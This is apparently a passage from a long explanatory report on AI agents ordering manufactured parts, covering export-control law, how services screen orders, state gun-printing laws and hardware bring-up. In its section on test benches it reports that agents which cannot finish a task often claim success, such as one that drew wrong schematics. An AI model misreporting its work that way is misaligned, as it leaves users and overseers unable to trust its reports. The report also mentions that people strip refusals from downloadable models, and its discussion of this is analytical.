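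That last point matters a great deal for small orders, since a $10 bracket going to a private address is unlikely to raise a red flag. But an AI agent might raise one by accident if its user never explained what the bracket was for. If the factory asked, the agent would have to say it didn't know, which would sound evasive.

The rules for advanced chips are much stricter. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that took effect on November 19. It requires chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled when the designer isn't approved or authorised, and it narrowed the ways to overcome that presumption. A machine shop that receives a drawing from a stranger faces no comparable rule.

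### When the factory is in Europe, Britain or China

Other countries have similar laws that also treat some files as exports. In the European Union, Regulation 2021/821 covers dual-use items, while each member state licenses military exports itself. Emailing a listed drawing to someone outside the EU or making it available for them to download is an export. Most dual-use items can move between member states without a licence.

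The United Kingdom has a similar system under its Export Control Order 2008. Since Brexit, the law has treated a listed drawing that a British company sends to a German workshop as an export, though a general licence covers most dual-use cases.

China's Export Control Law, in force since December 2020, covers dual-use, military and nuclear items and their technical data. Exporters of listed dual-use items must give the Ministry of Commerce documents about the end user and intended use, so a Chinese factory may ask a foreign customer for a signed statement of both. Only specially authorised companies may export military goods.

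| Regime | Main list | Does sending a listed design abroad count? | Items not on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, ITAR | US Munitions List | Yes | Outside the ITAR |
| US, EAR | Commerce Control List | Yes | Licence for some countries, recipients and uses |
| EU | Dual-use list, plus military lists | Yes | Licence for some weapons-related and military uses |
| UK | Strategic export control lists | Yes | Licence for some weapons-related and military uses |
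| China | Dual-use and military lists | Yes | Licence if the exporter knows, or should know, of certain security risks |

China also restricts exports to particular foreign companies, and in April 2025 it banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American entities. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that the ministry suspended this ban for a further two months from November 10, in line with the latest trade talks. The ban could therefore return in January, as could the American Affiliates Rule. During the suspension, an exporter sending dual-use items to any of the 16 should still apply to the ministry for a licence.

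When a foreign customer uploads a file to a Chinese factory, the laws of both countries usually apply, each to a different stage. If the customer is in Ohio, US law covers sending the file to China, and Chinese law covers exporting the finished part. If the customer is in Germany, EU and German law cover the upload. US law may also apply if the drawing originally came from an American company, because the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover sending American technology from one foreign country to another. The EAR state that obeying one country's export law doesn't excuse breaking another's.

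American components can also bring a Chinese-made product under US law. Suppose JLCPCB assembles the air-quality sensor's board with some American chips and ships it to Brazil. The main test is

r = C/V

where C is the value of the controlled American content and V the value of the whole board. For most destinations, the EAR don't apply on this ground if r is 25% or less, and for a few heavily sanctioned countries the limit is 10%. Only chips that would need a licence for Brazil count towards C, so a board full of ordinary American chips scores zero. Some sensitive items have no minimum, including many military and spacecraft components in products bound for arms-embargoed countries. Other rules cover certain foreign goods made with American technology, even if they contain no American parts.

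A customer in Brazil who draws an original bracket and has it machined in China normally has no dealings with US export law. The Chinese factory has to decide whether the bracket needs a Chinese export licence, which it almost certainly doesn't.

### Who is liable when an agent uploads the file

Neither the Commerce Department nor the State Department appears to have published guidance on how export-control law applies when an AI agent sends a drawing to a factory, and there seem to be no decided cases or detailed legal analyses. The existing rules suggest an answer for the simple cases.

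Export-control law places duties on people and organisations, not on AI agents. The EAR define the exporter as the person in the United States with the authority to decide on and control the export. If an agent uploads a drawing on a company's behalf, the exporter is most likely the company, which would find it hard to argue that software made the decision. 3D Systems had to answer for a server that copied emails to Germany without anybody choosing to send each one.

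Not knowing that the file needed a licence isn't a full defence. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), a US appeals court accepted that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties under the EAR without proving knowledge. The department alleged knowledge in only four of the 19 violations by 3D Systems. For criminal penalties, however, prosecutors have to prove that the person acted wilfully.

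Knowledge makes a case more serious, and its legal definition includes awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness from a person's "willful avoidance of facts", so a user who lets an agent accept every export declaration unread might be worse off than one who made an honest mistake about a drawing.

If the agent uploads the file to an American service and the service forwards it abroad, the service is responsible for that export. The Quickparts settlements penalised 3D Systems, not the customers who had asked it for quotes. The customer might share the blame if its agent marked a controlled drawing as unrestricted.

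The AI developer's position is much less clear. Many agents run on the developer's servers, so a drawing may reach another country, or a foreign national on the developer's staff, before the agent opens the factory's website. As with the German server, this could already be an export. Who is liable might depend on what the developer promised about where it keeps data, and on whether it knew what the files contained. A developer that only supplies the model is probably not the exporter, but the EAR also penalise anyone who causes or assists a violation.

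These rules would be even harder to apply to an agent that acted without any user's instructions. Investigators could start with the account holder, the payer and the recipient, though an upload made only to get a price may have no payer. A person identified this way might have known nothing about the file, and the department would have to show that this person was responsible for sending it.

### What the law leaves untouched

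Most objects that people order from these services are EAR99 or the equivalent under other countries' rules. The motor bracket, the sensor's plastic case and a hobbyist's Arduino adapter can normally cross most borders without a licence, and so can their design files. The customer still has to avoid embargoed countries and restricted recipients.

Published designs, including those for much open hardware, generally fall outside the EAR. An important exception is that a file posted online remains subject to the EAR if a machine can use it directly to make a firearm's frame or receiver.

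Purely domestic orders face the fewest checks. When one American sends technical data to another inside the United States, neither regime treats it as an export. An American workshop that makes a dual-use part for an American customer needs no export licence and generally has no duty to ask what the part is for. But it breaks the law if it sells the part knowing the buyer will export it illegally. Treasury sanctions also apply domestically, manufacturers of ITAR-controlled items must register, and separate laws cover guns and explosives.

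If an AI agent with an American user orders a machined part from an American workshop for delivery to an American address, export-control law will rarely prevent the order unless the part is on the Munitions List. The law restricts where designs and goods go, so it provides little protection against somebody who wants to build something harmful without sending anything abroad. Any further check depends mostly on other laws and on what the service chooses to refuse.

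## How services screen customers and parts

A service can refuse an order even if it is legal. To decide, it can check the customer (who is ordering, where the goods are going and for what use) or the part. Published policies rely mostly on checking the customer, and often on the customer's own word. Checking parts is much harder, because a shape rarely reveals what someone will do with it. New York and California passed laws in 2026 that could require 3D printers to check parts anyway, if the technology proves feasible.

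### What services refuse and what they ask

At Xometry, the customer declares whether export-control law restricts a part. The quote page has an ITAR/EAR option, which Xometry tells customers not to select for EAR99 parts, since it can offer those to its whole global network. Work clearly marked as ITAR goes only to ITAR suppliers. If a drawing is marked only as one that "may" contain controlled data, Xometry might ask the customer about it, and it won't edit the wording for them. These rules should prevent a repeat of the Quickparts case, in which staff sent customers' drawings to China, but they depend on customers marking their drawings correctly. Xometry has a separate policy for firearms.

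Fictiv, an American manufacturing platform, checks more of this itself. In March, Fictiv (2026) announced that it would confirm the export classification of regulated parts and use software to detect controlled work. The examples it gives are propulsion components and commercial spacecraft hardware, whose makers usually know that the rules apply to them.

Circuit-board companies tend to ask customers to promise not to use their products for prohibited purposes. According to Atlas PCB's *Export Compliance*, the board maker refuses ITAR designs and forbids customers to use its boards in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. LCSC, the component distributor in the same group as JLCPCB, requires buyers to warrant that they won't use its products for such weapons, for rocket systems, or for "internal repression". It also bars buyers from using its more tightly controlled products to make advanced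 computing chips.

A buyer's promise makes lying riskier and gives the seller some evidence of good faith if an investigator calls, but it won't stop a buyer who intends to break it. For a $10 order, it may be the only check a company can afford.

Small workshops can use their own judgement. Midlands3D, a British printing company, refuses anything its staff believe is related to firearms or could be considered part of a weapon, according to *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms*. The company admits that avoiding printing weapon components by accident is increasingly difficult, and says modern materials can turn even decorations and costume props into working weapons.

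A flat ban is simpler to apply. The University of Central Florida (UCF) Machine Shop's *Forms & Policies* prohibits all firearm parts, knives and blades, so a machinist there only has to recognise a blade, not work out who will use it. A commercial workshop with the same rule would turn away people who make kitchen knives.

Some checks don't involve the part. According to SparkFun's *Export Compliance*, the American electronics seller uses software to compare the buyer, the recipient and their addresses on every order with US government lists. SparkFun may email to ask for more information if an order is going abroad or to a freight forwarder.

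Services can also keep screening customers after accepting them. Hackaday's *JLCPCB Locking Accounts, Mentions “Risky IP Addresses, Activities”* (2025) reproduces an email in which JLCPCB's risk control team told a user in October 2025 that it would permanently close their account that December for compliance reasons. The user could finish existing orders, collect stored components and withdraw any balance. The email didn't identify what the user had done wrong.

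| Service | What it refuses or restricts | What the decision rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Xometry | Sends marked ITAR work only to ITAR suppliers | Customer's selection and the wording on the drawing |
| Atlas PCB | ITAR designs and several weapons uses | Customer's own assessment of the design |
| LCSC | Weapons of mass destruction, rockets, repression | Buyer's promise |
| Midlands3D | Anything that seems related to firearms or weapons | Staff judgement |
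| SparkFun | Buyers and recipients on US government lists | Software, sometimes followed by emailed questions |
| SendCutSend | Designs copied without permission | Customer's assurance |

SendCutSend's rule protects other designers and is unrelated to safety. But staff at SendCutSend and Xometry check files after an order, and can presumably stop a job if they recognise a gun component. At JLC's scale, staff probably don't check most files this way.

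### Why the part itself is hard to judge

Fabbaloo's *California’s AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that a part's purpose matters most, and its geometry doesn't determine that. The trade blog asks how software could tell a gun barrel from a tube, or a replica weapon from a real one. Knowing the material helps a little, since a soft plastic tube can't do what a steel one can, but hydraulic equipment also needs strong steel tubes.

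This problem is worse because customers routinely buy the parts of one product from several companies. The air-quality sensor's board might come from JLCPCB, its case from Protolabs and its screws from a shop, so none of these suppliers sees the whole device. A marketplace that hides the customer and the product from its workshops, as Xometry does, gives machinists even less information.

Circuit boards may be the hardest parts to screen. A board with a radio, a processor and four motor controllers could fly a toy or something much more dangerous, and the difference may lie in software that the customer loads after delivery. In that case, a reviewer couldn't tell which it was from the board's design.

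Companies that make synthetic DNA have an easier version of this problem. Customers order a sequence of genetic letters, which many companies compare with databases of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. A close match is informative regardless of what the customer says, because the sequence largely determines what the molecule does. The company can then ask whether the customer has a legitimate reason to work with that organism. No database could screen steel brackets this way. Still, DNA screening is far from reliable. In a test that MIT researchers described in 2024, 36 of 38 companies supplied fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

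### Software that recognises gun parts

Firearms are the main exception, because some of their parts have distinctive shapes and their designs circulate online. Software can reduce each uploaded model to a set of measurements, compare these with a library of known gun parts, and reject any design that is too similar. *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb, 2026), an Associated Press report, quotes an employee of Physna, an Ohio developer of shape-search software, who calls the method mature and "ready to be applied to this problem". This is a vendor's assessment, given without an error rate.

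The rate matters enormously, because almost every order is innocent. If p is the share of orders that are for prohibited parts, d the share of those that the software catches, and f the share of innocent orders that it flags by mistake, the share of flags that are correct is

pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

Suppose one order in 100,000 is for a prohibited part, and the software catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. These figures are invented and probably overstate the software's accuracy. Only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. A service with JLC's 57,000 orders a day would get about 570 false alarms daily and catch a prohibited part about every other day. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take 47 hours of work a day, or about six full-time employees. JLC could afford that. A small workshop would have far fewer orders and might manage by looking at each one.

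A stricter similarity threshold reduces false alarms but lets more real gun parts through. Techdirt's *California’s 3D Printer Law Would Criminalize Open Source* (2026) includes the objection that both kinds of error would be "enormous". The objection may well be right, but neither "enormous" nor Physna's "mature" is a measurement.

Recognizing a part is harder on a home printer than at a service. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, most printers receive a long list of movements instead of the model itself. Its example file for a simple rectangular part has 173,490 lines. EFF argues that many printers lack the computing power to rebuild the shape from such a file, so the manufacturer would have to send every design to an outside server or restrict the printer to one approved program for preparing files.

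An on-demand service avoids both difficulties because it already has the full model and employs people who can review a flagged design. Customers give up little extra privacy, since they have already sent the service their files. Shape recognition should work best at these services, if it works at all.

### The New York and California laws

The new laws regulate machines instead of services. New York's governor signed the state's version as part of the budget on May 27, 2026, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). Public.Law's *N.Y. Executive Law Section 837-AA* also covers subtractive machines, which remove material. These clearly include CNC mills and might include the laser cutter that made the motor bracket.

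New York must convene a working group of experts within 90 days of the law taking effect. The group then has a year to recommend minimum standards for blocking technology, and the state has nine months to turn them into rules. The state may also build a library of gun designs, including scans of seized weapons, and share it with manufacturers and software developers. If the group decides that blocking isn't feasible, the state doesn't have to issue any rules until the group decides that it is.

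California's AB 2047 became law on September 26, 2026, in a much weaker form than its sponsors wanted. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) describes the June version, which set fixed deadlines, made it a crime to disable the blocking technology in order to make guns, and allowed civil penalties of $25,000 per violation. The June version also required limits on false positives and false negatives, while acknowledging that no software would catch every gun part.

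Legislators removed all of that in the summer. The final text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026) makes the ban depend on ASTM International, a private body that writes industrial standards. California's Department of Justice must start checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard demonstrating that blocking is feasible. If it has, the department gets 24 months to write its own rules, and the ban on selling printers without the technology starts a year after that. A standard published just before the cutoff of July 1, 2029 could lead to a ban as late as mid-2032. If no standard exists by the cutoff, the department can stop checking.

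| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered | 3D printers and computer-controlled cutting machines | 3D printers |
| Who decides whether blocking is feasible | State working group | ASTM, then the Department of Justice |
| If it isn't feasible | No rules until the group changes its mind | No requirement |
| When the sales rule could start | 2029 or later | One year after the department publishes its rules |

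As of December 2026, neither law yet requires any machine to block anything. *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (Morales, 2026) reports that California's requirement exempts existing machines. Other states have considered similar measures, including Washington's HB 2321.

These laws would affect on-demand services only indirectly. A California printing company that bought a new machine after the ban began would get one with blocking technology, because the summer amendments also removed an exemption for certain industrial printers. The company could keep using its old machines. A factory in Shenzhen that prints a part and ships it to California isn't selling a printer there, so the rule wouldn't apply to it. Parts that an AI agent orders online would rarely be made on a machine covered by either law.

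### The argument over blocking

Everytown for Gun Safety, the advocacy group that sponsored California's bill, argues that police usually find homemade guns only after somebody has made them. Its submission to the Judiciary Committee lists cases from a six-month period, including a San Jose teenager arrested with 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. The Office of Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan (2026), who introduced the bill, presented blocking as a way to prevent gun violence rather than react to it. Manhattan District Attorney Alvin Bragg says New York's law could be "a complete game changer" (ABC7 New York, *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns*, 2026).

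The bill's author cited an Everytown report that police recoveries of 3D-printed guns rose by 1,000% between 2020 and 2024, though that could be a rise from a very low level. Lieb gives federal figures for all privately made guns that police recovered from crimes and reported, which rose from about 1,600 in 2017 to nearly 27,500 in 2023. The federal report didn't separate printed guns from those built from kits or machined parts. EFF maintains that people nearly always commit gun violence with commercial firearms. Both claims can be true, and the growth is a reason for concern even if the total is still small.

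Opponents' main practical objection is that blocking will stop the wrong people. EFF expects it to catch toys, film props and decorations that look like guns, while people determined to make real ones carry on. The head of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that his group supports the legislation but that "it's not going to work". Everytown replied to the Judiciary Committee that the technology already exists and the law would only make manufacturers use it. If so, ASTM should have little trouble writing a standard. Fabbaloo suspects that legislators left the decision to ASTM to avoid voting against gun control on technical grounds.

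EFF also worries that a printer manufacturer that must approve every print could use the same system to make customers buy its own plastic, or to block repair parts that infringe a trademark. In July, EFF welcomed two changes to New York's law. Legislators had reduced the charge for sharing certain gun files from a felony to a misdemeanour, and had dropped a rule that would have ended online sales of 3D printers. But EFF complained that the working group doesn't have to meet in public or protect consumers.

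Courts may ultimately decide whether the bill stands. The California Senate Judiciary Committee saw little risk under the Second Amendment because the bill regulates the sale of machines, not guns. The California Rifle & Pistol Association disagrees and calls the mandate a de facto ban on ordinary printers. The committee was less sure about free speech. A federal appeals court ruled in 2026 that computer code gets First Amendment protection only if it expresses something, and the committee thought blocking software was arguably just functional.

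### What covert purchases have found

Undercover tests show how sellers respond to buyers who shouldn't get the goods. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, secretly bought military night-vision scopes and other sensitive equipment from American companies. The GAO also found few restrictions on selling such items within the United States, which is still broadly true for most dual-use goods.

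Later results were mixed. In 2017, the GAO reported that its investigators had tried 72 times to buy guns from private sellers on ordinary websites while posing as people who couldn't lawfully have them. All 72 attempts failed, mostly because the sellers refused. In 2022, it reported that two companies had sold its investigators radioactive material that they had no valid licence to buy. Sellers can evidently refuse when an item is obviously dangerous and they know the rule, but even the licensing system for radioactive material didn't ensure that they would.

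All three tests involved finished goods or materials with a name and a catalogue entry, which a custom part lacks. Screening would probably be weaker for a machined bracket than in these tests, because the seller would first have to work out what the part was.

### How much 3D printing helps a weapons programme

The scholarly debate about 3D printing and weapons of mass destruction has mostly concerned states with their own printers. In *3D Printing the Bomb?* (2015), Matthew Kroenig and Tristan Volpe warned that a government might print sensitive parts for a nuclear programme instead of importing them, and that other countries would then lose one of their best chances to detect the programme.

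Kolja Brockmann and Robert Kelley were less concerned in a 2018 report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They stressed that printing demanding parts still requires expensive machines, suitable metal powder, careful finishing and experienced people. A printer also doesn't remove the need for nuclear material. They still wanted governments to monitor the technology, especially transfers of design files. In 2017, the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies published a paper on whether hobbyist communities could add to the risk.

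On-demand services weaken part of the sceptical case, because a customer doesn't need to own the machine or know how to run it. But the customer has to show the design to an outside company, which keeps a copy, knows the delivery address and may ask questions. A government with a secret programme would have good reason to avoid that. A small group without its own workshop has less choice, so services matter more to it, both because they can make its parts and because someone there might notice what it is doing.

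These works predate AI agents that can design parts and place orders. An agent might supply some of the missing design experience, but it can't produce restricted materials or inspect a finished part by hand.

### When the customer is an AI agent

An AI agent can request quotes from ten services as easily as from one. Software can process the extra files, but the staff who handle unusual orders can't speed up in the same way. A workshop that relies on staff judgement, such as Midlands3D, would struggle with the extra requests sooner than a company that only checks addresses.

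A vague or clumsy answer about a part's purpose used to give an experienced salesperson some reason to worry. An agent can now write a clear, plausible answer for anyone, in any language, so good writing is weak evidence that a customer is honest. A service would do better to check facts independently, such as whether the company exists and does work that would require the part.

Screening may also flag honest users. An agent that works from a data centre and opens many pages quickly might look suspicious to a risk team like JLCPCB's. It is not known whether agents had anything to do with the account closures in 2025.

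In some ways, agents leave investigators more evidence than human customers do. A person may sketch a part and order it without writing down why, but an agent usually gets written instructions. Its operator or developer may keep logs of those instructions, along with every file the agent made and every page it opened. Investigators can match these logs with the payment and the delivery address. However, the logs help mostly after the fact, and the factory doesn't normally see them.

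The AI model designing a device may be best placed to screen the project, because it has the full design and often information about its intended use, while a workshop sees only one part. The leading AI developers train their models to refuse help with weapons, so a model can refuse a project even if each supplier would have accepted its part of the order. However, users can lie to the model, and people can remove the refusals from models whose weights they can download.

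For that reason, services can't rely on the model to screen orders. a2a2p, the project that reviews designs for agents, requires participating manufacturers to screen orders themselves and publish their policies. An honest agent can also read a published policy before uploading a design and tell its user, for example, that the workshop won't make knives.

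## Assembling, wiring and testing the delivered parts

Suppose every part of the air-quality sensor has arrived and matches its file. The box holds an assembled circuit board, a plastic case in two halves, a battery, a small screen with a flat cable, and four screws. Somebody now has to solder on a battery connector that the board factory didn't fit, plug in the battery and screen, load the software, calibrate the readings, and diagnose any faults, such as a screen that stays dark. They then have to fit the board into the case without pinching the cable and mount the case on a wall. An AI agent can write instructions for all of this, but by itself it can do only the software steps, and somebody has to plug in a USB cable first.

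### Why machines place chips and people plug in cables

Machines already do most circuit board assembly. The work suits them because every component lies the same way up on its reel and the board is flat and rigid. To make a different board, the factory mostly loads a different file and different reels. *The Role of Automation & Robotics in Wire Harness Assembly* (Sundaram, 2025) contrasts this with wire harnesses, the bundles of wires and connectors that link a machine's parts. People have traditionally routed, bundled and secured these by hand.

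Wire harness work is mostly manual, according to two estimates that roughly agree. Siemens' *modernizing wire harness manufacturing with a model based approach* (2020) estimates that about 85% of all harness manufacturing operations are manual. In Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Has the wire harness finally become robot-ready?*, Ingo Busche of Audi says that automation covers no more than about 10% in large parts of harness manufacturing and assembly. Siemens sells software to harness makers and Busche works on an automation project, so both have some reason to stress how manual the work is.

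*Overview of Computer Vision Techniques in Robotized Wire Harness Assembly* (2023) describes how one car plant divides harness installation between machines and workers. Machines prepare the packed harness, and lifting equipment carries it into the car. Workers then untangle, route, fasten and connect it. None of these figures covers small gadgets, but connecting the sensor's battery lead and screen cable is the same kind of job on a smaller scale.

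Soft materials are one cause, because a wire changes shape whenever something touches it and a robot can't rely on finding its end where it last was. Aaron Hall, an engineer at Nissan, calls a wire "unpredictable and almost uncontrollable unless you have a grasp on the entire thing". Nissan and the University of Tennessee got a robot to repeatedly push a 1.6 mm terminal into a 1.8 mm opening, with 0.1 mm of clearance on each side. The job gets harder as earlier wires fill the connector and block the way.

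Variation is another problem. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) describe a robot that their company, the chipmaker Analog Devices, first programmed conventionally to plug in cable connectors. It worked under controlled conditions, but changes in lighting disrupted it. Even switching to a similar connector with a different number of contacts required recalibrating and reprogramming, which took significant time.

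That effort only pays off in large batches. If it costs F to set up a robot for one product, and each unit costs h by hand and m by machine, the robot is cheaper only when the number of units N satisfies

N > F / (h − m)

If the machine cost $20,000 to set up, and assembly cost $5 per sensor by hand and $1 by machine (invented but plausible figures), automation would save the factory money only on orders of more than 5,000 sensors. Aircraft harnesses come in many versions and small batches, and *Robot-Assisted Assembly of Wiring Harnesses for Airplanes* (González Huarte, 2025) describes fully automating their production as infeasible and proposes robots that help the workers instead.

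Designers can let machines do more of this work by changing the product. Busche's project, Next2OEM, reached about 90% automation in a research demonstrator by designing the harness and the production equipment together, with connectors that a machine can reach and wires that follow predictable routes. The figure doesn't show what an ordinary factory would achieve.

An agent that designs its own device can apply the same idea by choosing a screen that plugs straight into the board and a case that snaps shut, which would remove the cable and the four screws. I expect this to help more than any robot the agent could currently hire, because it leaves fewer connections to make and check.

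### Bring-up, one step at a time

Bring-up starts with a visual inspection, with the power off, for solder bridging two pins, chips facing the wrong way and missing parts. An agent can do much of this by comparing sharp photographs with the placement drawing, and its attention won't drift on a board with many components. A person has to take the photographs, tilting the board so that the light catches the joints. Joints hidden under a chip don't show in any photograph.

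The same person then sets a multimeter to measure resistance and touches one probe to the power input and the other to ground. A reading near zero usually means a short circuit, so the agent should tell them not to connect the battery.

A bench supply with a current limit is the safest source for the first power-up. If the sensor should draw about 80 milliamps at 5 volts, a sensible limit might be 150 milliamps. Power is voltage times current, so a fault can receive at most 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 watts. A phone charger that delivers 3 amps could put 15 watts into the same fault, enough to burn out a small chip. Many bench supplies accept commands over USB, so an agent can set the limit, watch the current and cut the power faster than a person could. Somebody still has to attach the leads the right way round. A person can also smell burning or feel that a chip is hot, while the agent would need a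 thermal camera to detect the heat.

The agent also depends on what that person tells it. In *WIP: Chat-Debugging* (2026), a student did the handwork while GPT-4o, by now an old model, suggested causes and tests, ordered by how hard or slow each test would be. When he typed only "test LED", it replied with questions about his set-up, where a less cautious model might have just told him to connect the LED. His answers showed that he wanted to connect it to an 11.1-volt lithium battery. GPT-4o explained the danger and how to calculate a resistor that would limit the current. A typical red LED needs about 2 volts and 20 milliamps, so the resistor should be (11.1 − 2) / 0.02 = 455 ohms.

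The person next measures the supply voltages, which engineers call rails. The sensor's battery provides about 3.7 volts, and a regulator reduces this to 3.3 volts for the processor. With a 5% tolerance, the meter should show between 3.14 and 3.46 volts. An agent can explain where to put the probe and what a wrong reading suggests. For example, 3.7 volts on the processor's rail probably means that the regulator is passing the battery voltage through unchanged. The person needs a steady hand, because the pins may be half a millimetre apart and a probe that touches two at once can destroy the chip. An agent that plans ahead can put large test pads on the board so that the person can probe those instead.

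Agents need the least help with programming. Once a person has connected the board, and perhaps held down a button, the agent can load software, read the messages the board sends back, and try again. JLCPCB will do the first loading for a fee. However, according to *EmbedGym* (2026), embedded code that compiles and loads without errors may frequently fail on real hardware. The board's messages can also look normal when the code is wrong. A bug that appears only when an input changes will stay hidden if the board sits on a desk with steady sensor readings and nobody presses its buttons. *EmbedGym* avoids this problem by simulating the processor and the parts attached to it, so an agent can vary the inputs in software. The simulation can't reveal physical faults such as a cracked solder joint.

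The last tests check the interfaces, for example whether the processor can communicate with the gas sensor, the screen lights up, the battery charges and the Wi-Fi reaches the next room. An agent can write test software that reports most of these results, but a person has to look at the screen or point a camera at it, and carry the device into the next room to test the Wi-Fi.

Calibration turns the sensor's raw output into a true reading, often with a straight line:

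true value = a × raw value + b

The agent can calculate a and b from two measurements in air of known composition. For carbon dioxide, fresh outdoor air is a cheap reference for the first, at a little over 420 parts per million. The second needs a bottle of test gas or a trusted instrument, and somebody has to put the sensor next to it.

If a test fails, an agent may correctly diagnose the fault but still need a skilled person to repair it. For example, if the screen is dark because one tiny component is bad, replacing that component takes tweezers, hot air and some practice. Someone who can't do this may have to wait for a new board.

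Bad wiring instructions can create faults. *PCEVAL* (Song, Lee and Jeon, 2026) gave 13 language models 50 electronics projects of the kind taught in schools and tested the results in simulation. The best model, o3-mini, listed the right connections 66% of the time. It produced a valid layout for a breadboard (a plastic board with rows of holes for wires) only 45% of the time, and 25.5% of the time on the hardest projects. These models date from early 2025 or before, and current ones would almost certainly do better. The gap between listing connections and laying them out still matters because someone who can't read a circuit diagram will follow a wrong wiring plan exactly.

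### Benches that an agent can run

Much of this handwork is moving probes and reading meters, which permanently connected instruments can replace. In *Toward Full Autonomous Laboratory Instrumentation Control with Large Language Models* (2026), a researcher built a single-pixel camera by planning and setting up the equipment and having ChatGPT write the code to control it. For an instrument with an unusual interface, the researcher added the manufacturer's documentation to the prompts and corrected the code until the instrument responded properly.

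*LoopHIL* (2026) goes further and lets agents work on a bench of radio equipment. When asked to reduce the energy use of a low-power radio tag, most agents cut its power by 19 to 96% while the tag still sent valid messages. The bench has two safeguards that any similar set-up would need. Hard-coded limits block some commands, because an agent that controls a radio could otherwise transmit illegally. The agent also doesn't grade its own work, because models that can't finish a task often report success. Snorkel AI's agent did this when it drew wrong schematics in KiCad.

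The agent in *JARVIS* (2026) designs, builds and tests circuit boards without a person moving them. Each board clips into an open frame, which sits in a base, and both have tabs that a robot arm can grip. The arm carries the frame and base together from machine to machine, including onto a printer's heated bed. After the test, the arm lowers the frame over a pin that pushes the finished board out, then presses the frame onto the next blank board.

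The agent in *JARVIS* also checks the oscilloscope's probe settings before it measures, and stops if they don't match its records. Probes often pass on only a tenth of the voltage, so with the wrong setting, a 3.3-volt signal can look like 33 volts or 0.33. If a signal is too large or too small for the screen, the agent adjusts the scale and measures again.

This is the clearest evidence that an agent can handle bring-up without hands, but the bench relies on adapters that present every board to the robot in the same way. A board of another size needs another adapter, and people had to build and arrange the machines. An agent that orders from ordinary websites has no such bench. If companies rented out benches by the hour, as they do servers, an agent could have small boards tested, but it would still need a person or a factory to fit the battery and close the case.

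### Paying for hands

An agent can pay a contract manufacturer to assemble and test a product from written instructions. One such manufacturer built the prototypes of the device that GPT-6 Astra designed for OpenAI. Agents therefore may not get stuck once the parts arrive, but this depends on what the manufacturer needs from its customer.

The factory first needs work instructions with details that the design files leave out, such as how far to insert the screen's cable and when to close the latch. An agent can write these instructions well and illustrate them from its CAD model, but the model may not show that a real cable springs back out of the case. The factory usually discovers such problems on the first unit, then sends a photograph and a question.

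The factory also needs a test fixture, the rig that checks each finished board. *Enginursday*, a post by an engineer at the electronics company SparkFun, describes how the company's fixtures improved over eleven years. In 2007, the fixtures worked half the time at best, and technicians had to handle them carefully to avoid breaking the many loose wires. From about 2009, SparkFun designed a custom circuit board for every fixture, with spring-loaded pins that press against the product. It later built one general-purpose tester, the Flying Jalapeno, and added a small board for each new product. For one infrared sensor, the added board needed only a connector, five LEDs and four spring pins.

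An agent could design that small board and order it like any other, but the fixture itself then has to be tested and debugged. SparkFun's staff soldered their fixtures by hand and moved programming off Windows computers because automatic updates kept breaking the drivers. If a new fixture rejects a new sensor, either could be at fault.

A reference unit helps to settle that question. It is a finished device that everyone agrees is good, and the factory keeps it for comparison. A new design has no such device yet, so the agent has to approve one of the first units without having held it. If that unit has a loose cable, the factory may copy the fault in the rest.

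Questions also come up that nobody planned for. *Fixing a Tiny Corner of the Supply Chain* (2021), a post on the bunniestudios blog by Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer based in Singapore, gives an example. For a $565 pocket computer called Precursor, Huang ordered a couple of thousand oscillators, tiny parts that give chips a steady beat, at $0.68 each. After 28 weeks, the distributor cancelled the order. The manufacturer would sell only 18,000 at a time, for about $12,000. His buyers in China found some elsewhere for up to $1.05 each, but they were still about 300 short and asked him to step in. The missing parts cost less than $200, but without them he couldn't ship roughly $170,000 worth of orders.

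Switching to another oscillator, as many people would have done, would have shortened the computer's standby time from just over 50 hours to about 40. It would also have required a new radio certification, which would have cost several thousand dollars and taken some weeks. Huang instead placed orders for the original part on one seller's website, but the seller's representative couldn't find them. Finally he phoned the distributor Digikey, where a sales representative worked out that a misconfigured database was hiding the part. The oscillators reached the factory less than two weeks later, just in time.

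An agent could have searched those websites more patiently than Huang did, and perhaps made the phone call too. It would have struggled more with an email from the factory offering a replacement oscillator with the same frequency and footprint. Whoever answered it had to know that this harmless-looking change would invalidate the certification, and the assembly files didn't include that information.

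Some knowledge is hard to put in writing, such as how a cable latch feels when it has closed properly. Engineers call this tacit knowledge. In the comments under SparkFun's post, a reader looking at a photograph of the Flying Jalapeno asked whether one pin was unsoldered. The engineer replied that the solder hadn't flowed up through the hole, probably because he had joined the pin to a large area of copper, which draws heat away. A colleague suggested running the soldering machine more slowly there, but warned that too much heat can burn the copper pad off the board. He described working with the machine as "50/50 art and science".

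A stranger found this fault from a picture, so a remote agent might have found it too. Fixing it took experience with that machine, which the agent can buy from a contract manufacturer along with the labour. Knowledge about the product is harder to buy, because a factory building its first air-quality sensor doesn't know how firmly the lid should close or whether a slight rattle matters either.

Companies often deal with this by sending an engineer to watch the first production run. An agent can't go, but it can hire an inspector near the factory or ask for video, which software is getting better at following. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy at finding the moment when something happens, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of just under a second. That could help an agent find when a worker closed the latch, but not determine whether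 it clicked.

An agent that writes good instructions could probably hire a contract manufacturer to assemble a small batch of a simple product. It would have more difficulty judging whether the first units are acceptable. A contract manufacturer is rarely practical for a single sensor, so the user or a local technician would assemble it.

### How far robots have replaced the hands

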